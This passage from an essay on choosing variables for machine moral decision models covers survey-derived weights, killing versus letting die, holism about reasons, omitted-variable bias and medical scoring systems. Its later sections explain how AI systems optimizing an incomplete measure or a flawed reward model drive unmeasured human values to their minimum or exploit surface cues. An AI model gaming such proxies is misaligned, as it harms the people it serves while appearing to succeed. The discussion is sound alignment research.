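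A designer who finds such a conflict should ask what produced it. If people use working hours to guess at quality of life, adding quality of life to the descriptions should shrink or remove the effect of working hours. If the effect of a disability remains when prognosis is the same, the researchers can show participants the pattern in their own choices. Participants who disown the pattern give the designer a good reason to leave disability out of the model, and the designer can examine the arguments of any who defend it.

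When nobody can go back to the participants, it is safer to keep an inferred variable out of the working model until somebody gives a reason for it. It is still worth keeping on the list of candidates, because people can be right about a case without being able to explain why. For example, many people who are sure that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five would struggle to state the principle.

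### When people count the wrong things

People may agree, in both what they say and what they choose, on a variable that ought not to count, such as social worth. In Chan's second survey, 46% counted a history of violent crime against a patient, and 28% counted past contributions to society in a patient's favour, although most were neutral about contributions. Neither fact changes how much a ventilator helps the patient. Chan and colleagues accept that popularity doesn't make a variable ethical, but they argue that public opinion still matters because publicly funded hospitals should respond to their communities and doctors need the public's trust. This is a good argument for consulting people and for explaining a policy that goes against their views, but it doesn't show that social worth should count.

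One reply is to screen the variables for legitimacy before anyone makes a choice. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their descriptions, so their algorithm could not learn from participants to use it. The German commission's ban on choosing crash victims by personal features works the same way. But the screening needs a standard, and a vote count is a poor one, since criminal record and contribution to society passed it. Law and professional guidance are better places to start, though both can be wrong. It is also useful to require, for each variable, a reason that bears on the purpose of the decision and could be given to the patient who loses.

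The screening should cover the reasons for using a variable as well as the variable itself. If the only acceptable reason for considering past drinking is that it predicts damage to the new kidney, the model should record the predicted damage instead. Otherwise the weight on drinking will include other people's wish to punish drinkers. Removing a variable also doesn't remove everything connected with it. Some of Keswani's participants pointed out that obesity can result from poverty and that using criminal records could make existing injustices worse.

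Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it is relevant that one of two possible kidney recipients has made a large donation to medical research. Respondents to an open survey would probably never mention such a donation. If it appeared on a list, some people would say it was relevant, as they did for past contributions. In a forced choice, many would probably pick the patient who had donated because the two patients differed in no other way, and a tie-breaking algorithm would then pick that patient every time.

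Gratitude, which is on Ross's list of duties, is a reason to count the research donation, and so perhaps is the hope of encouraging more gifts. But only people with money can make large donations, so the variable would partly record wealth, and 41% of the people in Chan's first survey said unprompted that economic status should not count. If the model recorded only large sums, someone who gave a month's wages would get no credit for it. The US-wide kidney exchange already gives weight to whether a patient has previously donated an organ, which is easier to defend. That patient gave up something that rich and poor people both have, and may need a transplant more urgently because they have only one kidney left. On balance, the research donation should fail the screening, although a society that wanted to reward it could do so without depriving another patient of a kidney.

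Another reply to the objection is that people would choose better if they knew more and had to discuss their reasons. Freedman's participants had to guess what skin cancer in remission meant for survival, and a doctor could have told them. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group studies a question and tries to reach agreement, but they didn't test one. Their interviews are modest evidence that talking changes which variables people count, but not that it changes them for the better. The participant who brought working hours back in did so after reflection, and many people would object to giving kidneys to whoever can work longest.

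Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that combining many people's views can help, because one person's odd mistakes tend to cancel out. This is true of independent mistakes. If 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of judging a variable correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice gives each of them a 60% chance of judging it wrongly, the majority will be wrong just as often. Including patients, donors, surgeons and people from different communities makes a shared prejudice less likely, though some prejudices are common to all these groups.

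Averages can also hide disagreement. In Chan's second survey, the average answer on a patient's low expected quality of life was 0.03, almost neutral. Yet 59% of participants thought it should count, some for the patient and some against. A designer who looked only at the average would drop a variable that most participants considered relevant.

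## Testing a variable by comparing cases

A designer can get candidate variables from books, experts and surveys, and then has to test each one. The standard test is a contrast pair, two cases that differ in only one respect. If the correct verdicts differ, that respect must be the reason. A contrast pair tests a variable that somebody has already named, unlike a clash between an ethicist's verdicts, which shows that some variable is missing.

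### Smith, Jones and the bathtub

In 1973 the American Medical Association declared that a dying patient or the family may decide to stop extraordinary treatment, but that a doctor may not intentionally end a life. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), the philosopher James Rachels replied that this policy depends on a distinction between killing and letting die that has no moral importance in itself.

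Rachels imagined two men, each of whom will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones goes into the bathroom to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches, ready to push his head back under, but the boy drowns without Jones doing anything. Rachels thinks Jones could not defend himself by saying "I only let him die."

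Rachels requires the two cases to be exactly alike in every other way, because real cases mislead. Most killings people hear about are terrible crimes, while most cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors acting out of kindness. The motive varies along with the act, so people may blame the act for a fault in the motive.

His argument has five steps:

1. The two cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
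2. Smith behaves no worse than Jones.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in this pair.
4. If a difference makes no moral difference in one such pair, it makes none anywhere.
5. So a lethal injection is no worse in itself than withholding treatment.

Rachels doesn't state the fourth step. He moves from the bathroom case to the hospital case by saying that "the point is the same". In a companion article, *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), he calls the general claim the Equivalence Thesis.

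A designer who accepted the whole argument would delete Conitzer and colleagues' label for passive actions. But their train example, in which one stranger dies either way, is a contrast pair for the same variable, and many people judge its two options differently. Unless those people are mistaken, either Smith behaved worse than Jones or the argument's fourth step is false.

Rachels's bathtub cases are also poorly suited to detecting a small moral difference, because both men behave so badly that a slightly worse act would be hard to notice. And Rachels compares the conduct of two men, whereas a machine has to compare the options open to it.

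Another of Rachels's arguments doesn't need the fourth step. When a newborn had Down's syndrome and a blocked intestine, parents and doctors sometimes decided against a simple operation, and the baby died. Babies with Down's syndrome but no blockage lived. Rachels argues that, whatever one thinks of those decisions, they should not have depended on whether the baby's intestine was blocked. The blockage mattered only because doctors thought they could let a baby die but not kill one. Keeping a doubtful variable in the model can therefore do harm too.

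### The additive fallacy

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) attacked arguments of this kind. According to Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, the objection is that they rely on the unstated assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. If that assumption holds, replacing "lets die" with "kills" changes the total by the same amount in every case, so if it makes no difference in the bathroom case, it makes none in the hospital case.

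Some moral views don't fit a simple sum. Brown borrows an example from Graham Oddie, based on Kant, in which a person's happiness makes things better if she is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Someone who tested happiness only on virtuous people would conclude that it always makes things better.

Rachels's argument could still hold in some cases where the effects of variables do not simply add up. Suppose that planning a killing in advance makes it twice as bad. The effect of killing would then vary from case to case but never be zero. The fourth step fails only if a variable can have no effect in one case and some effect in another.

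Brown also defends addition, properly defined. The naive version makes the value of "X and Y" the value of X plus the value of Y. But if Y is X, then "X and X" is just X, so the value of X must equal twice itself, and everything has a value of zero. The mistake is counting overlapping parts twice. In the corrected version, the value of "virtuous and happy" is the value of "virtuous" plus the value of "happy if virtuous". This is compatible with Kant's view, so Brown suggests that Kagan's target is a *naive* additive fallacy. A designer can still add up points, provided that some of the things scored are combinations.

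### Facts that change sides

Jonathan Dancy makes a stronger claim, known as holism about reasons. As PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* describes it, a fact that favours an act in one case may have no bearing in a second and count against it in a third. Dancy uses holism to support particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on principles.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), holism is the claim that a fact could count differently in another possible case, even if it counts the same way in every actual one. The entry's example is a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way. In Dancy's vocabulary, an appreciative audience is an enabler, which allows the humour to count, and offensiveness may be a defeater, which stops it from counting.

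A fact that favors an action can be outweighed without becoming a reason against it. NC State (2018) reports a study in which 141 philosophers and 528 people in the United States judged scenarios. Dubljević, one of the researchers, says that telling the truth can be immoral if someone does it maliciously and it causes harm. We can test whether truthfulness has become a reason against speaking by comparing the malicious truth with a malicious lie that does the same harm. Someone who ruins a colleague by revealing her illness would hardly have done better to invent one. So the truth of the remark was outweighed, or perhaps stopped counting, but it was not a reason against making the remark.

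Humour passes the same test. An offensive joke may well be worse than an equally offensive remark that isn't funny, because people will repeat the joke and laugh at its victim.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini makes a similar comparison for killing. A man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and everyone inside will die unless they kill him. Suppose that killing him is permissible. In a second version, they can clear the exit by wounding him gravely, and in a third, they need only ask him to make an effort. Guarini judges the first case to be morally much closer to the second than to the third. That makes sense if the killing still counts against the act but is outweighed by the lives saved. If it no longer counted, the people would have no reason to wound the man instead when they could.

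Other examples are less clear. A promise that nobody can keep gives no reason to keep it, but a machine's list of options shouldn't include impossible ones anyway. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses a case of Derek Parfit's in which extra people come to exist, with lives that are worth living but less good than everyone else's. Parfit calls this inequality a bad feature but says that it does not make the outcome worse, and Dancy has to work out how both could be true.

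The examples therefore make it plausible that *some* facts count for an act in one case and against it in another, which is less than Dancy claims. Garrett Cullity defends this middle position in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), holding that some descriptive facts vary in this way and others do not.

### Was the variable too coarse?

Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, can say that Dancy described the reasons too coarsely. Brad Hooker and several others have proposed that a reason includes the conditions that Dancy leaves outside it. On this view, the full reason for making a funny remark is that it would be funny, harmless and welcome, which always counts in favour of making it.

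Mrs. B misheard the robot's question and refused. A holist would say her refusal would have counted as a reason if she had understood the question, while Hooker would say that only an informed refusal was ever a reason. On either view, the model needs to record whether she understood.

A drawback of Hooker's reply is that if a reason includes every condition it depends on, the same reason may seldom occur twice. A variable representing such a reason in a model would be almost a full description of one situation, so verdicts on old cases would help little with new ones.

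Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism, the view that reasons shift with context, for the sake of argument. They point out that the shifts may still follow a pattern that somebody can write down. They find a holist principle in Kant, whom they read as holding that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action if it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is, which holism doesn't settle.

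| View | What it implies for the list | What a pair with no difference establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact has a fixed effect | Keep the variables simple and add up their weights | The variable can go |
| Hooker: reasons include their conditions | Split each variable until it always counts the same way | The variable can go, if it is fine enough |
| McKeever and Ridge: context matters in a pattern | Add the conditions that change how other variables count | The variable has no effect against that background |
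| Dancy: no principles needed | Don't expect any fixed list to be sufficient | The variable has no effect in that case |

McKeever and Ridge's view is the most useful working assumption, because it lets a designer record that a verdict depends on a variable before philosophers agree on what a reason is. It also makes the list of variables longer. For example, an appreciative audience isn't itself a reason to say anything, but changing the audience can change the verdict, so the audience is morally relevant and belongs in the model.

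If Dancy is right, any written pattern will fail somewhere, which is a good argument for giving a machine a narrow job. Graff (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*. He doubts that machines will have full moral competence but thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where picking out the relevant facts plays a smaller role.

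### When the average effect is zero

Return to Mrs. C, who fell in her bathroom. Let x be 1 for an option that tells her daughter and 0 for one that does not. Let z be 1 if the daughter has been mistreating her and 0 otherwise. Suppose that telling the daughter adds 2 points to an option when z is 0 and subtracts 2 when z is 1, and that z is 1 in half of the homes where the robot works. (The numbers are invented.)

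The average effect of x is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. A team that looked only at averages, like those Awad and colleagues calculated for the Moral Machine, would drop x and think it had lost nothing. But the robot might have to choose between messaging the daughter and messaging the nurse when the other variables put one of them ahead by a single point.

| Ahead on the other variables | Mistreatment (z) | Effect of x on messaging the daughter | Right choice | Choice without x |
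|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, by 1 | No | +2 | Daughter, by 1 | Nurse |
| Nurse, by 1 | Yes | −2 | Nurse, by 3 | Nurse |
| Daughter, by 1 | No | +2 | Daughter, by 3 | Daughter |
| Daughter, by 1 | Yes | −2 | Nurse, by 1 | Daughter |

Without x, the robot gets the first and last rows wrong. It fails to tell a kind daughter in one and alerts an abusive daughter in the other. The same happens whenever the lead is less than 2 points. If the lead is more than 2, x never changes the choice, so a team that tested only such cases would also think x is irrelevant.

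Testing x against a single background can be worse than averaging. If the team considered only kind daughters, it would give x a weight of +2 everywhere. In homes with mistreatment, the score for telling the daughter would then be 4 points too high, compared with 2 if the model left x out. The team could also leave out z by mistake if it tested z only on robots that can't contact the daughter, because mistreatment would make no difference there in this example.

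### Writing the dependence into a model

A weighted sum of x and z can't represent this case, because x would need a weight of +2 in some homes and −2 in others. With a product term added, the effect can be written as 2x − 4xz, which is 2 when x is 1 and z is 0, and −2 when both are 1.

The designer could instead replace x with two finer variables, "tells a kind daughter", weighted +2, and "tells an abusive daughter", weighted −2. This puts Hooker's reply into arithmetic and gives exactly the same totals, so the philosophical dispute makes no difference to the robot's choice here. But either way, the designer has many combinations to consider, since ten variables form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

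Exceptions are another way to express dependence. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) treats a reason as a default, a rule that supports a conclusion unless something interferes. Some defaults have priority over others. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a review of his later book of the same title gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Under one default, he is a pacifist if he is a Quaker, and under another, he is not a pacifist if he is a Republican. If the Quaker default has priority, it follows that he is a pacifist.

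Horty's theory also covers exclusion, in which a reason removes another from consideration instead of outranking it. The medicine robot could use three rules:

- **Rule A:** if the patient refuses, accept the refusal.
- **Rule B:** if missing the dose would do harm, ask again. Rule A outranks this one.
- **Rule C:** if the patient misheard the question, ignore rule A.

Mr. A refuses on religious grounds. Rules A and B both apply to him, and the robot accepts his refusal because rule A ranks higher. For Mrs. B, rule C removes rule A, so the robot asks again. So a refusal can count in one case and not in another, as Dancy says, but three general rules produce both results.

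Such rules cover only the exceptions written into them. If the robot has no information that Mrs. B misheard, rule C isn't triggered and rule A applies as usual. A designer can reduce this risk by adding a rule for "unknown", so that the robot doesn't treat a case with missing information as a normal one.

Neural networks can learn from examples how a verdict depends on the variables, without anyone writing the terms of the model. Dancy suggested in 1999 that such networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles, and Guarini tried the idea on very small networks. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes Guarini's first network, which learned from 22 cases and then classified 38 more. In one training case, Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives, which Guarini marked as permissible. In another, Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, which he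 marked as impermissible. The network did fairly well, but it could treat sex, an irrelevant variable, as relevant if the training cases lacked contrast pairs that showed the same act with Jack and Jill exchanged.

Guarini trained a 2013 version on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The cases combined two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. He trained it to classify allowing someone to die in order to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing for the same purpose as impermissible. He then gave it fragments that were not in its training data. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, and it classified a fragment with the escape from a burden but a blank in place of the action as permissible.

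Guarini concluded that, in the network, killing counts against an act and escape from a burden counts in its favour, even when the two occur together. He argued that if the combination counted only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain how a learner could apply old cases to new ones. In his earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he also doubted that such networks support Dancy's particularism.

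Guarini supplied the moral verdicts, so these experiments are evidence of how a network can store them, but not evidence that killing is worse than letting die. He also chose every phrase the network could receive, so it could learn how the listed facts combine but could not detect that a fact was missing.

### A testing procedure

It would be convenient to test a variable with everything else removed. Dancy objects that this makes no sense, since whether a promise counts depends on other facts, such as whether anyone can keep it. Guarini proposes removing only the other reasons and leaving in place the conditions that allow the tested one to count. As he admits, this works only if no fact does both jobs. Mrs. C's blow to the head does both, because it is a reason to call for help and may also leave her unable to make a decision that the robot should respect. A design team therefore has to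 try several backgrounds:

1. Write several base cases that differ widely from one another. Make the options nearly equal in each, so that even a weak variable can change the verdict.
2. In each base case, change one variable at a time and ask for the verdict and the reason. State any fact that people would otherwise guess. For example, if one patient is older, say whether the prognosis is the same. (Changing a detail that should *not* matter, such as the colour of the bath mat, checks the judges.)
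3. Change the variables two at a time. For each pair, compare the effect of one variable when the other is absent with its effect when the other is present. If the effects differ, add a product term, an exception or a finer variable.
4. When a change makes no difference, record "no effect against this background", not "irrelevant". List the backgrounds that nobody tried.

With ten yes-or-no variables, each base case requires judging 56 cases: the base case itself, ten with one variable changed and 45 with two. Five base cases require at most 280 judgments, which is a lot of work for a panel but far less than judging all 1,024 descriptions. The procedure can still miss an effect that depends on three or more variables, unless one of the base cases contains the right combination.

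Part of the record for one variable, Mrs. C's request that the robot tell nobody, might look like this:

| Background | Verdict if she asks for secrecy | Verdict if she does not | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruised knee, thinking clearly, alone | Keep quiet and check hourly | Message the nurse | Counts for silence |
| Blow to the head, takes blood thinners | Call an ambulance | Call an ambulance | No effect against this background |
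| Small bruise, visitor in the next room, cause of the fall unclear | Message the nurse, in case the visitor is putting pressure on her | Urge her to tell someone herself | Counts for reporting |
| Advanced dementia | – | – | Not tried |

A team that tested only the first background would give her request a fixed weight in favour of silence, and that weight would help hide an assault in the third.

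## Calculating what an omitted variable does to the verdict

Suppose the designers of Mrs. C's robot forget to include humiliation as a variable, although she told them she couldn't bear anyone seeing pictures of her on the bathroom floor. The harm depends on how closely matched the robot's options are, where its weights came from, and whether it picks from a fixed set of options or makes its own plans.

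### When the verdict flips

The robot adds up points to choose between sending the nurse a report with pictures and keeping quiet while checking every hour. In this invented example, the report leads by 2 points on the recorded variables. Counting humiliation, which the model omits, would take 3 points off the report's score. The true difference is 2 − 3 = −1, so the robot should keep quiet, but it sends the report.

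Let d be the recorded difference between two options and o the difference that the omitted variable would make. The model's verdict depends on d, but the correct verdict depends on d + o. Including the variable therefore reverses the verdict when o has the opposite sign to d and is larger in absolute value. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) gives a condition of the same form for when switching the reference group can reverse the conclusion of a statistical method that explains gaps between groups.

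Nobody can know o for a variable that nobody has thought of, but a designer can work out how often it would change the verdict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that o follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the robot's cases, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About two-thirds of the time, o lies between −2 and +2. A lead flips when o is negative and its absolute value is greater than the lead.

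| Recorded lead | Share of verdicts reversed | Average loss when that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 1.4 points |
| 1 | 31% | 1.3 points |
| 2 | 16% | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 2% | 0.7 points |

Close calls are therefore the least reliable verdicts. A mistake in one can still matter, because the options are almost equal only on the recorded variables. When the omitted variable reverses a lead of 0.5, the option that the robot rejected is better by 1.4 points on average.

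The percentages depend only on the ratio of the lead to the standard deviation. A team can estimate the standard deviation by giving ethicists full accounts of past cases. If the ethicists overturn about 16% of the verdicts that had a lead of 2, the standard deviation is about 2, or somewhat less if some of those reversals are the ethicists' mistakes. The standard deviation grows with the number of omitted variables. Four unrelated omitted variables with a standard deviation of 1 each have a combined standard deviation of 2, because the squares of their standard deviations add up to 4.

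Some omitted variables tend to favor one option. If humiliation lowers the score for reporting by an average of 1 point, with the same standard deviation of 2, including it would reverse a 2-point lead for reporting in 31% of cases, but a 2-point lead for silence in only 7%.

The bell curve suits an omission made up of many small, unrelated facts, but not a rare and serious one. Suppose that a visitor pushed the resident in 4% of falls, and that a push lowers the score for keeping quiet by 10 points. The standard deviation of the omitted effect is still about 2 points, but any lead for silence below 10 points flips in 4% of cases, whether it is 0.5 or 8. Under the bell curve, a lead of 8 would flip about three times in 100,000. A team that reviewed only close calls would miss many of the assaults, so it should also check a random sample of the clear-cut cases.

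### When the weights are wrong too

The calculations so far have used correct weights for the recorded variables. A robot that learns its weights from people's judgments can also get these weights wrong, because the learning method attributes the omitted variable's effect to the recorded variables.

Suppose a nurse scores three old reports. Each detail in a report is worth 1 point to her, and each point of humiliation takes off 3. Most of the details were pictures, so humiliation rose by half a point for every detail. (The numbers are again invented.)

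| Details (x) | Humiliation (z) | Nurse's score (x − 3z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |

A program that has only the details and the scores will estimate that each detail lowers the score by half a point, when it actually raises the score by 1.

If the true score is bx + cz, and k is the slope of z on x (the average rise in z when x rises by 1), then replacing z with kx gives (b + ck)x. The learned weight is b + ck, which here is 1 + (−3 × 0.5) = −0.5. Statisticians call the extra ck omitted-variable bias. It is zero if the omitted variable has no weight (c = 0) or is unrelated to x (k = 0). In this example, the sign would have been right if k had been below one-third.

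The wrong weight gives the right score for all three old reports, but the true weight of +1 would not. The wrong weight fails when the agency switches to written reports. A text with four details and no pictures is worth 4 points, but the program scores it at −2, below an empty message, so the robot would leave out the fact that Mrs. C hit her head.

Testing the program on more of the old reports would not reveal the problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned objectives that predict people's preferences well in tests but lead to poor behaviour once a machine acts on them. One possible cause is a feature that affects the preferences but that the learner cannot observe. Many methods for teaching robots assume this won't happen. As *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot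 Interaction* (2022) points out, they give the robot a set of features in advance, and the robot learns only the weights.

Language models have a similar problem. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) examines a reward model (a program that scores possible answers) that learned to rely on surface cues because those cues predicted the preferred answer in its training data. The proposed correction is to give some training examples more weight than others and retrain the model.

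Researchers who run a survey can set k to zero by design. Freedman and colleagues combined each age with each level of drinking, so neither variable could absorb the other's effect. But if respondents guess an unstated variable from a stated one, such as life expectancy from age, k is no longer zero.

Even a balanced survey can get the size of a weight wrong if researchers omit a variable and analyse the answers with a nonlinear model such as Bradley-Terry. *OSCAR* (2026), which concerns rankings of AI systems, cites earlier work on this bias in randomised experiments. Suppose one patient's advantage on a recorded variable would, on its own, lead 73% of people to choose her, which corresponds to a weight of 1. An unrecorded variable, unrelated to the first, adds 2 to her score in half of the comparisons and subtracts 2 in the other half. People then choose her 95% of the time in one half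 and 27% in the other, or 61% overall. A program without the second variable would estimate the weight from that 61% and get 0.45 instead of 1. The sign is still right, so the error may not matter for breaking ties, but it would mislead anyone who compared the weight with one from another survey.

If a designer suspects that a variable is missing, the simplest check is to fit the model with and without it. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) compares models with two variables, one variable and no variables by counting how often one model gives the actual outcome a higher probability than another does. The model with both variables gave the higher probability far more than half of the time.

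*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) offers a partial test for variables that nobody suspects. In a Bradley-Terry model, if the log-odds are 1 for choosing A over B and 1 for choosing B over C, they must add up to 2 for choosing A over C. If people's choices give 0.5 instead, no single set of scores fits, perhaps because people paid attention to different things in different pairs. But choices shaped by a steady habit, such as preferring concise answers, can pass this test perfectly, even though the habit reverses a pair whenever its effect is larger than the difference in what people were attending to. The test would also have missed a panel of doctors who all ignored patient autonomy in the same way.

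### When the machine looks for new options

A robot that makes its own plans, instead of picking one of six options, may do something that its designers never considered and that is worse than all six. If its only goal is to prevent falls, it might persuade Mrs. C to stay in her chair all day, which would keep her from falling but take away most of her freedom.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this kind of harm is unavoidable. Their model has four parts:

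- The world has L attributes that people value, and each has a lowest possible level.
- People's utility, U, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited. Every attribute costs something, so people can't have the most of everything.
- The robot gets a measure that covers only J of the L attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the measure is as high as possible.

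The first proof shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the measure is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the measure, and increase its score.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which this makes people worse off. It requires that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.) Then, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push people to that level or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Take all the feasible states with at least that much utility, and pick the one that scores highest on the measure. The robot can always beat its score by cutting the omitted attribute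 further and putting the resources this frees into the attributes that the measure includes, so the state it approaches can't be one of them. The requirement is also necessary, because without it the harm is no longer guaranteed for every such measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can total at most 100. The designers measure only ad revenue and engagement quality. The table shows how the system changes from an invented starting point, assuming that it treats the two measured attributes alike and the two omitted ones alike.

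| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Measure | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

People's utility rises until all four attributes are equal, then falls. The last step adds 0.14 to the measure but lowers utility by almost 2 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they measured.

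This differs from reversal and from distorted weights because the machine's search changes the omitted variable. Diversity and revenue compete for the same screen space, so the states with the most revenue have little diversity, and a system that searches harder is more likely to find them. More options would not have this effect if the omitted variable were unrelated to the score. If humiliation has nothing to do with the recorded points, the highest-scoring of a thousand reports is, on average, no more humiliating than the others.

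### Remedies and replies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose stopping the robot from changing any attribute outside the measure, so that any gain in the measure is a gain for people. They also propose that people keep revising the measure. People would fill it with the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, let the robot run briefly, and choose again. In the example, they would start with revenue and engagement and stop when all four attributes reached 5.

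Revising the measure works only if the robot is slow enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. A robot that destroyed diversity for a tiny gain in revenue would do harm at once, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. At each stage, the robot may change only the most valuable and least valuable attributes, trading one against the other. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best possible state.

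Designers are unlikely to have the knowledge these remedies require. In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one referee objected that nobody can work out which attributes matter most without knowing people's true utility function. Anyone who knew that function could simply give it to the robot. The same referee pointed out that keeping an attribute fixed can be undesirable. If the measure omits the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

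Another referee objected that the paper assumes an AI able to do almost anything, whereas engineers build and test systems for particular tasks. This is a good objection for Mrs. C's robot, which has six options, but a weaker one for agents that rewrite, test and run a company's software, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses as its example.

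*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests a different remedy. Contracts can't cover every circumstance either, but people know that some actions are wrong even when a contract doesn't mention them. A robot would need a similar way to penalize actions that a community considers wrongful. Inverse reward design, a related proposal, treats the designer's stated measure as evidence of what the designer wanted.

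In 2026 the philosopher Sven Neth argued in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem's main condition is too weak and too strong. Suppose people value x and y equally, and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both started at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, because y can't fall below 0. The theorem's condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee a loss. It is also too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and a measure can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

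Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If so, maximising the measure eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The condition holds when x and y start at 3 but not when they start at 2. It is also easier to apply, since a designer can ask whether any number of prevented falls would make up for Mrs. C losing all her freedom. Like the original theorem, it concerns only where the process ends, not how soon the harm begins.

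Neth suggests stopping when things start getting worse. People then need to know only the direction of change, though he admits that even this can be hard to judge because the harm may come late or have another cause.

A measure can include every attribute people value and still lead to a bad outcome if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such measures in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They prove that if people are badly off in any state where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another, some measure of this kind leads the system to that state. In the recommendation example, suppose the measure gives revenue a weight of 100 and the other three attributes a weight of 1 each. The system ends with revenue at about 10 and the others at about 0.1, so utility is 10.3, which is lower than the 14.14 people got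 when the measure left out two attributes. The proof shows that such measures exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

Marklund and colleagues recently proved that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system that pursues a fixed measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe in their model, because it takes skill to do that much damage. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as stopping at the second row of the recommendation table would.

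Even a small error in the measure can change which policy is best. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system gets one-twentieth of the full reward for reaching a state that is only a means to its goal, and its best policy is to stay there and never pursue the goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) adds that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps, even without deliberate deception.

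### When leaving a variable out does no harm

A model that only ranks given options can safely omit a variable that contributes equally to all of them. A variable can have the same value for every option and still contribute unequally. Whether Mrs. C takes blood thinners doesn't depend on what the robot does, but if she takes them, calling for help is more valuable. Omitting a variable is also harmless if the variable always favours the option that is already ahead, or if its effect is always smaller than the lead. For example, if every lead is at least 5 points and humiliation never shifts the difference between options by more than 3, leaving it out won't change a verdict.

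When a model learns the weights of a weighted sum, omitting a variable unrelated to the recorded ones does not bias those weights, but it can still reverse individual verdicts. If the recorded variables exactly determine the omitted one, as the number of details determined humiliation in the nurse's three reports, the learned weights are wrong, but the verdicts are right as long as that relationship holds.

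When a machine searches for new options, it is safe to omit a variable if the machine can't affect it and it makes no difference to how good or bad the machine's possible actions are. It is also safe to omit a variable that is at its minimum in the best possible state. In another of Neth's examples, x and y share 5 units of resources and utility is x + 2y. Suppose neither can fall below 0. A system that maximises y alone then reduces x to 0 and reaches a utility of 10, the highest possible, because each unit adds twice as much utility when spent on y. The best life for Mrs. C would include some freedom, so her freedom is not like x.

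## Medical scoring systems that left out or replaced a variable

Hospitals have used scoring systems long enough to show how omitting a variable affects patients. Four well-documented cases are a British score for allocating livers, an American score for the same purpose, a model of deaths from pneumonia, and a score that selects patients for extra care. None of these systems acts alone. The liver scores rank patients, but surgeons can turn an organ down. The care score flags patients to doctors, and the pneumonia model was never used outside the research project that built it. Even so, a doctor who works from a ranking has little reason to look at the patients near the bottom, so the ranking can determine who gets treated.

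### The British liver score stops at five years

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, changed how it offers livers to adults. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims of the change as more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient from 28 variables, seven about the donor and 21 about the patient. The score is the patient's predicted survival with that liver minus their predicted survival without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

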